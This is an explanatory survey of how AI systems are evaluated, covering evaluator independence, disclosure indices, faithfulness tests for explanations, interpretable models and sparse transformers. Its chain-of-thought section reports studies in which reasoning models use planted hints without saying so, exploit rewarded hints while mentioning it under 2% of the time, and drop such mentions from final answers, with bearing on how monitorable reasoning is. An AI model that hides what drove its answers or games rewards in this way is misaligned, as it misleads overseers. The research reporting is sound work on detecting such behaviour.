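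Evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. NPR reports a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published rules for independent evaluation, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they are too weak. He says that their employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the rules can't stop evaluators from softening a report for fear of losing access next time. These are one critic's objections to the wording of the rules, and they don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. They do suggest that readers of an audit should check, for example, who paid for it, who chose what to examine and whether the company could block publication.

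### Does openness conflict with accuracy?

Publishing a fact about a model doesn't change its outputs, so openness doesn't directly reduce accuracy. But it can make accuracy harder to measure, because developers can train on published test questions. Chowdhury and Kumar say in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* that such test contamination makes a benchmark meaningless.

Outsiders need a test's questions to repeat it exactly, but hiding the questions protects the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, therefore have secrets to protect. An evaluator who runs hidden questions on a company's computers may reveal them to the company, while a company that hands over its model risks losing control of it. A partial solution is to publish the scoring method and some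 sample questions and keep the other questions hidden, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its games. Developers could also report how much their training data overlap with public tests, so that readers could discount inflated scores.

Openness could also conflict with accuracy if the companies with the most capable models have the most reason to withhold information. They may want to protect their methods from competitors, and copyright lawsuits give them a reason not to list their training data. The 2025 index partly supports this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 upstream points. The models that used the most computing, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, also came from the developers that disclosed the least about their computing use.

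The pattern is different for information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for safeguards, compared with averages of 32% and 37% across all 13 companies. xAI, which Wan and colleagues also place at the technical frontier, earned no points in either category. Mistral and Midjourney earned no upstream points, so secrecy about data and computing is not limited to the most capable models.

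IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without losing its lead, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less of a lead to protect. The index covers only 13 companies, which is too few to separate the effect of a model's capability on its maker's score from the effect of the maker's customer base. It covers models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since replaced.

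Choosing a model with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download its internal numbers, does not guarantee a buyer more openness overall. In the 2025 index, the five companies with open-weight models averaged about 50 points and the other eight about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the four leading models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it also reports that none of 16 notable open releases included a full account of the training data. A buyer who gave up three points for an open model could inspect and run it, but could not check whether its developer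 had trained it on the test.

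## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the system?

Disclosure alone doesn't tell people why a system gave an answer, so developers also offer explanations, such as a photograph with the important pixels marked or a paragraph of reasons. An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it convinces people, without being *faithful*, meaning true of the system. Suppose an image classifier recognises cows by the grass behind them. Most people would probably prefer an explanation that marks the cow's head to one that marks the grass, even though only the second is faithful. They would then be surprised when the classifier missed a cow on a beach.

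Faithfulness is hard to test because evaluators don't already know what produced an output. They can only check things that should follow if the explanation is true. For example, an image classifier should do worse when someone covers the pixels marked as important, and a person who has read the explanation should be better at predicting what the system does next.

### Three levels of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

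| Level | Example | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations | High: experts' time and a carefully designed experiment | The result may not apply to other tasks |
| Lay people on a simplified task | People predict a model's output from its explanation | Moderate: participants are cheaper and easier to find | The simplified task may leave out what makes the real one hard |
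| A formal proxy without people | A program counts the rules in a model | Low | The proxy may have little to do with what people understand |

An explanation that helps experts do their work is useful, but it may not be true. Doctors might make fewer mistakes because reading any explanation slows them down. Some tests with lay people measure only plausibility. For example, people asked to choose the better of two explanations for why a system labeled a photo "cow" will probably choose the one that highlights the cow's head, whether or not the system relied on it. Asking people to predict the system's output from an explanation is a better test of truth, because a false explanation should lead them to wrong predictions.

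Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something useful. They also point out that some systems need no explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code, for example, needs none because people trust it after long use or can accept its mistakes.

### Removing what the explanation marks

Many explanations of image classifiers are *importance maps*, which give every pixel a score. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, which is how fast the classifier's score S for a category changes as the pixel x changes:

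importance = ∂S / ∂x

If the score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5, so a small change in x₁ changes the score six times as much as the same change in x₂.

An evaluator can test a map without involving people by replacing its highest-scoring pixels with a uniform colour and running the classifier again. If accuracy falls more than it does when random pixels are replaced, the map seems to have highlighted pixels that affected the classification.

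A photograph full of blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, and this distribution shift may lower accuracy even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs blanked out in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the first network failed mainly because the images were unlike its training data.

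Hooker and colleagues therefore propose *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images. Do this five times to average out chance.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after random removal. A better map causes a larger fall.

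ROAR, which retrains the model after removing inputs, was first tested on constructed data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. The test ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When inputs were removed without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the ranking wrongly looked good. With ROAR, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

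On three large sets of photographs, three common types of map (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) seemed to work under simple removal, but under ROAR they did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two other methods did far better than random. Both make 15 maps from slightly noisy copies of the image. One then averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

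ROAR takes a lot of computation, and Hooker and colleagues had to train more than a thousand networks. It also tests a different network from the one that the map explains. Suppose two pixels carry the same information and the original network uses only one of them. A true map marks that pixel, but the retrained network learns to use the other, and accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues remove different proportions of the pixels to reveal such duplicates, but a true map may never mark a pixel that the original network ignored. ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information about the category than which ones a particular network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is also persistently biased towards blurry maps.

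### Randomising the model

A saliency map cannot be faithful to a model if it would look the same for any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, check for this in two ways. They replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and see whether the map changes. They also train a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compare its maps with those of a normally trained network. The network trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing on new images, so if its maps match the normal network's, the maps cannot be showing what the normal network learned about the categories.

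Plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and needs no training. Because a neat outline of a bird would appear even with random weights, it can mislead a viewer into concluding that the network relied on the bird.

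With Integrated Gradients, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the scores no longer matched the original ones on which pixels counted for the category and which against it. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Plain gradients passed them but did no better than random choice under ROAR. Failing is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. When *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. If an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may look alike because there is nothing else to mark.

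### Can people predict what the system will do?

*Simulatability* is how well people can predict a system's output. To test an explanation, the evaluator has people make predictions with and without it:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The evaluator usually asks about a new or altered input, because an explanation of the original answer may simply state that answer. Hase and Bansal evaluated explanations this way in 2020, according to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which uses such a score as a training reward.

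Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model, a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two facts about an apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the rounded predictions were almost always the same, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

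The formula is a completely faithful explanation, because it is the model. People who saw the two-fact formula best predicted the model's output. In the first two experiments, those who saw the eight-fact formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-fact formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were. The experiment also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced, to test whether people could catch errors.

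| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning that the apartment was unusual | Harmful without the warning, no significant difference with it |

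Participants who saw the formula usually stayed closer to the inflated price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. The third and fourth experiments support this, since the harm disappeared when people had already studied the apartment or received a warning. But the participants were not property experts, and an estate agent might immediately notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

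A true explanation can fail to help people, and an explanation can also make people much more confident in their predictions without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. When participants could read GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

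Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. The explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30, far more than they raised the participants'. But a language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. A test that uses language models as readers is therefore weak evidence of how well people would understand the same explanation.

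### The hint test

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and a reader may take it as an explanation of the answer. The hint test checks whether it leaves out something that changed the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
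3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect for the model to report. The method assumes that the hint caused every switch, although a model might change some answers without it.

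The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), that paper found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

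Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints in the text changed about a third of the answers, giving 10,276 cases to examine. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

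The rates also depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
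|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The word search and Claude Sonnet 4 differ most in cases involving the professor's view. A model may mention that view, then argue for the same option on other grounds as if the view had played no part. The word search counts this as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 may not. The choice of judge also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the word search, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

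DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging may have been more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

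Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", and gives a different argument each time, the arguments probably did not produce both answers.

Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models reached the right answer even after researchers cut their reasoning short or inserted errors, so the answer did not fully depend on the text. The models that Yaldiz and colleagues studied, by contrast, nearly always adopted the answer that a substituted piece of reasoning supported. But even when the text does determine the answer, it may omit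 something that shaped the whole argument, such as a professor's opinion.

One objection to all of these tests is that they compare a model's outputs with one another, and so measure consistency rather than what happens inside the model. A contradiction is good evidence that an explanation is false, but consistency is weaker evidence that it is true.

### Do newer models' explanations help predict their behaviour?

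The hint test only works on models that fall for hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming uncommon among the most capable models, which leaves evaluators with few cases to study. Young's results suggest that explicit hints still work on many open-weight models, but a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model is more likely to stay useful as models improve.

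Mayne and colleagues instead measure simulatability, with language models making the predictions. A model reads a short profile, such as a heart patient's, then gives an answer and explains it. Another model sees the profile and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about a second profile that differs in at most two respects. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

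normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains across models ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. Across tasks, the gain was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

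Explanations could improve predictions even if models had no self-knowledge, because a sensible explanation from any source might help the predictor. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across five model families, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with a model's own explanations. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack, although the substitutes still produced about nine-tenths of the gain for the GPT-5 family.

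The explanations were sometimes misleading. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again.

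A prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is true, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Can an explanation omit a cause and still be useful?

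Every explanation leaves something out, and some researchers object that the hint test asks too much. An overseer reading a model's reasoning mainly wants to know whether the model is planning something harmful, which the reasoning can reveal without mentioning every influence. Sydney Von Arx and Amy Deng of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, say in the title of a 2025 post that written reasoning "may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness" (cited in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026). The hints in these tests are also very simple. A model can copy a suggested letter without working anything out, but it would probably have to write out the steps of a complicated plan. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found support the view that imperfect explanations still contain useful information.

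An explanation that omits a cause may omit the one that matters. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. Young reports that the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average gain in prediction gives little assurance about rare, serious cases. Their models had no clear reason to hide anything, and nobody yet knows whether the results would hold for a model that did.

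How much an omission matters therefore depends on what the overseer wants to catch. Written reasoning is more likely to expose a plan that takes many steps than a bias that acts in a single step, such as GPT-5.2's different treatment of the men and the women. Written reasoning can also be more useful to an overseer for some models than for others. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning.

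## Must a system that people can follow be less accurate?

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, so nobody has to test whether an explanation of it is true. But many developers avoid such models because they expect them to be less accurate.

Part of this belief is certainly correct. Suppose a developer could choose any model in a large set, and people can follow only some of them. Then

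lowest training error among the interpretable models ≥ lowest training error in the whole set

because every interpretable model also belongs to the whole set. Restricting the choice therefore cannot improve the best fit to the training data. It can still improve accuracy on new data, because a larger set contains more models that fit the training examples by luck. For a set of M models and n training examples, a standard bound states that, with 95% probability, every model's error rate on new data is within

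√((ln M + ln 40) / 2n)

of its training error rate. With 1,000 examples, this margin is 7.3 percentage points for a set of 1,000 models and 12.5 points for a set of a trillion. A complex model that fits the training data slightly better may therefore do better or worse on new data, and only a test can settle which.

### The model that got asthma wrong

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for *logistic regression*, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results. But another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them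 was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

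The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not easily find out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression for use with patients because anyone could find and change its weight for asthma.

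Test accuracy could not have revealed the fault, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. On the test data, a model that predicts 5% scores better than one that predicts 20%, even though a doctor considering sending the patient home needs the 20% figure. Using the model would change who receives intensive care and so cause a concept shift. Caruana (2017) imagines a model with an AUROC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and says it is still not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

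### An accurate model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a more flexible kind of interpretable model, a *generalised additive model* (GAM) with added pairs, or GA2M:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one fact, such as age, adds to the risk score. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, and people can view it as a coloured map. If the average risk is 10%, the score starts at about −2.2. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27 and lowers the risk to 7.8%, while being 86 adds 0.35 and raises it to 13.6%. The pneumonia model has 46 terms for single facts and 10 for pairs.

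The table gives AUROC for this task and for predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Interpretable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM (curves only) | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M (curves and pairs) | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many combined trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

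GA2M scored highest on pneumonia, but only about 470 of the test patients died, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The result is good evidence that interpretability reduced accuracy little, if at all, and weaker evidence that it improved accuracy. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

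The readmission test had 100,823 patients, so its figures are more precise. Logistic regression was 0.031 behind LogitBoost, while GA2M was almost level with it. There is a clear trade-off if only logistic regression counts as interpretable, but almost none if GA2M counts too. However, the GA2M model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to understand as a whole. Doctors can instead look at the terms that matter most for one patient, usually fewer than 100.

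GA2M also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. An expert can remove that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The edited model would be safer but would probably look less accurate, because the asthmatic patients in the test data died less often. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns even though it used logistic regression, which is also interpretable, so someone still has to inspect an interpretable model to find its faults.

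### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, developers should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to a *black box*, a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin points out that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users cannot tell which cases those are.

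Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 facts about each person. From records in Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

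Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of both kinds of error. The short model also gives clerks fewer facts to mistype. If clerks enter 1% of facts wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three facts.

COMPAS is a better example of needless secrecy than of needless complexity. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it. Her other examples are more relevant to complexity. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset.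 The team improved accuracy more by using interpretable models to find and correct errors in the data. Rudin helped develop CORELS, the prize-winning model and the grid models, so comparisons by people with no stake in these methods would be stronger evidence.

CORELS makes the price of simplicity explicit. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

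If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it lowers training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, although CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods build their rules step by step and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. If such a method performs poorly, the cause may be a poor search rather than a limit on what simple models can do.

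Babic and Cohen (2023), writing in a law review, share Rudin's distrust of separate explanations but not her optimism about accuracy. They argue that choosing an interpretable model, in medicine and elsewhere, will sometimes mean accepting lower accuracy, and that it is better to acknowledge this tradeoff openly.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin also offers a mathematical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model f for which

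training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss + θ

where θ is the loss of fit that the developer will tolerate. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

Suppose a share r of all possible models are good, and m simple models are drawn at random from all possible models. The chance that at least one simple model is good is about 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. With 526 simple models, this chance is 99.5% if 1% of all models are good, but only 41% if 0.1% are.

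Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample, so they also prove a version of their result under more natural conditions. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its loss. Whether simple models come close enough depends on the problem. In the pneumonia data, very low and very high body temperatures both raise the risk of death, which a curve in a GAM can represent but a straight line cannot.

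The Rashomon set must also be large. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so no model can predict perfectly and many do about equally well. Image labels have little of this noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A complex network can label such images almost perfectly, and perhaps no simple model comes close. Rudin therefore limits her claim mainly to noisy data in tables, and notes that complex networks dominate work on images and language.

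Developers cannot directly check whether the conditions hold for new data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several different kinds of algorithm, since similar scores are a sign of a large Rashomon set. The developer may find that one of the best methods is already simple, which ends the search. If every good method is complex, similar scores are a reason to keep looking for a simple model that is as accurate, but they don't prove that one exists.

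Semenova and colleagues also fitted larger and larger decision trees or polynomials to 52 public datasets. In all 52, training error fell at first and then levelled off, so beyond some point extra complexity reduced it very little. But a model at that point may still be too complex for a person to follow.

### Are simpler models easier to understand?

These comparisons mostly assume that people understand simple models better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) examined both this assumption and the trade-off itself in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which contradicts developers who use black boxes because they expect higher accuracy. But they also did not find interpretable models to be more explainable than black boxes.

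The apartment-price experiments in the previous section support Bell and colleagues' doubt. The eight-fact formula would be interpretable by most definitions, yet seeing it made people worse at predicting its output.

### Images

The case for interpretable models is weaker for images, because people can't make sense of a rule about single pixels. Rudin proposes adding a layer of *prototypes* to a neural network. During training, the network picks out typical parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and chooses a category from the weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

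The comparison with prototypes is part of the calculation, so it is a faithful account of the last step. But the layers before it are as hard to follow as ever. A person can see that the network matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's without knowing whether the colour, the texture or the background produced the match. Keeping these opaque layers also makes it easier for the network to match the accuracy of a black box.

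### Sparse language models

In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each internal unit affects many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models with far fewer connections. (A transformer is the design behind most current language models.) They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

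The researchers measured interpretability in three steps:

1. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of units that could do it to a set standard while every other unit stayed frozen at its average value. Such a group is called a *circuit*.
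3. They counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks. A lower number means a more interpretable model.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, which is evidence that it used those units. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the text.

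Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a closing bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a low count of connections, although the researchers studied only three tasks by hand and chose them because they looked simple.

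Gao and colleagues measured capability by how well the models predicted code, and interpretability by how small their circuits were. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the model larger gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because there were more places to put the connections.

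But the 16-fold figure compares models of equal capability and leaves out the computing needed to reach it. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability, because computer chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The team has also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

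Even the direction of the trade-off depends on how interpretability is measured. The team also tested whether each unit in a circuit could be reduced to two values, like a switch, without harming performance. Units that pass are easier to describe. By this measure, models of a given size generally became more interpretable when they had more nonzero weights, though the data were noisy. The result for circuit size was the opposite. A small circuit can also be hard to find in the full model. The main units for tracking nested lists have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace them without examples of the task.

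A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. It also counts every zero as trivially interpretable. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, the zeros alone would give a score of 99.9%, so only the result for nonzero weights is informative. One weight can also have different roles in several circuits, so explaining it doesn't explain everything the model does with it.

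Gao and colleagues are also trying to use sparse models to study ordinary ones without giving up capability. They train a sparse model alongside an existing model, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal states. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. The method has worked so far on small models and simple tasks. Because it uses the sparse model to explain another model, someone must test whether the explanation is faithful.

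### When the trade-off is real

At present, a language model that people can follow would be far less capable than an ordinary one built with the same computing budget. For noisy data in tables, the loss of accuracy is often small, provided that the recorded facts are meaningful and the developer tries curves or well-optimised rules as well as straight lines. But even a small loss could matter to a hospital with many patients, and the loss could be larger for some group of patients even when average scores are similar.

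Some apparent trade-offs result from how the models are compared. Rudin criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, an American military research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart contains no data, and its axes have no units. She also objects to comparing a tree-building method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and blaming interpretability for the difference in accuracy. Bell and colleagues' results expose a weakness in any chart that ranks models by type without testing whether people understand them.

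Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A buyer could then see how much accuracy the black box adds. A seller would have little reason to build a strong rival to its own product, but publishing the interpretable method's accuracy would at least let outsiders try to beat it. If the model decides who receives treatment, the buyer would also need to check whether the extra accuracy comes from patterns like the one for asthma, which would disappear once the hospital acted on the predictions.

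## Do systems that do well on one criterion do well on the others?

Most of the studies described so far compared accuracy with one other criterion. Someone choosing a system usually cares about several, and testing them all is expensive. If accurate systems also tended to be well calibrated and robust, an accuracy test could replace the other tests. Checking this requires measuring several criteria on the same systems. Three large studies have done so for language models, image classifiers and AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools.

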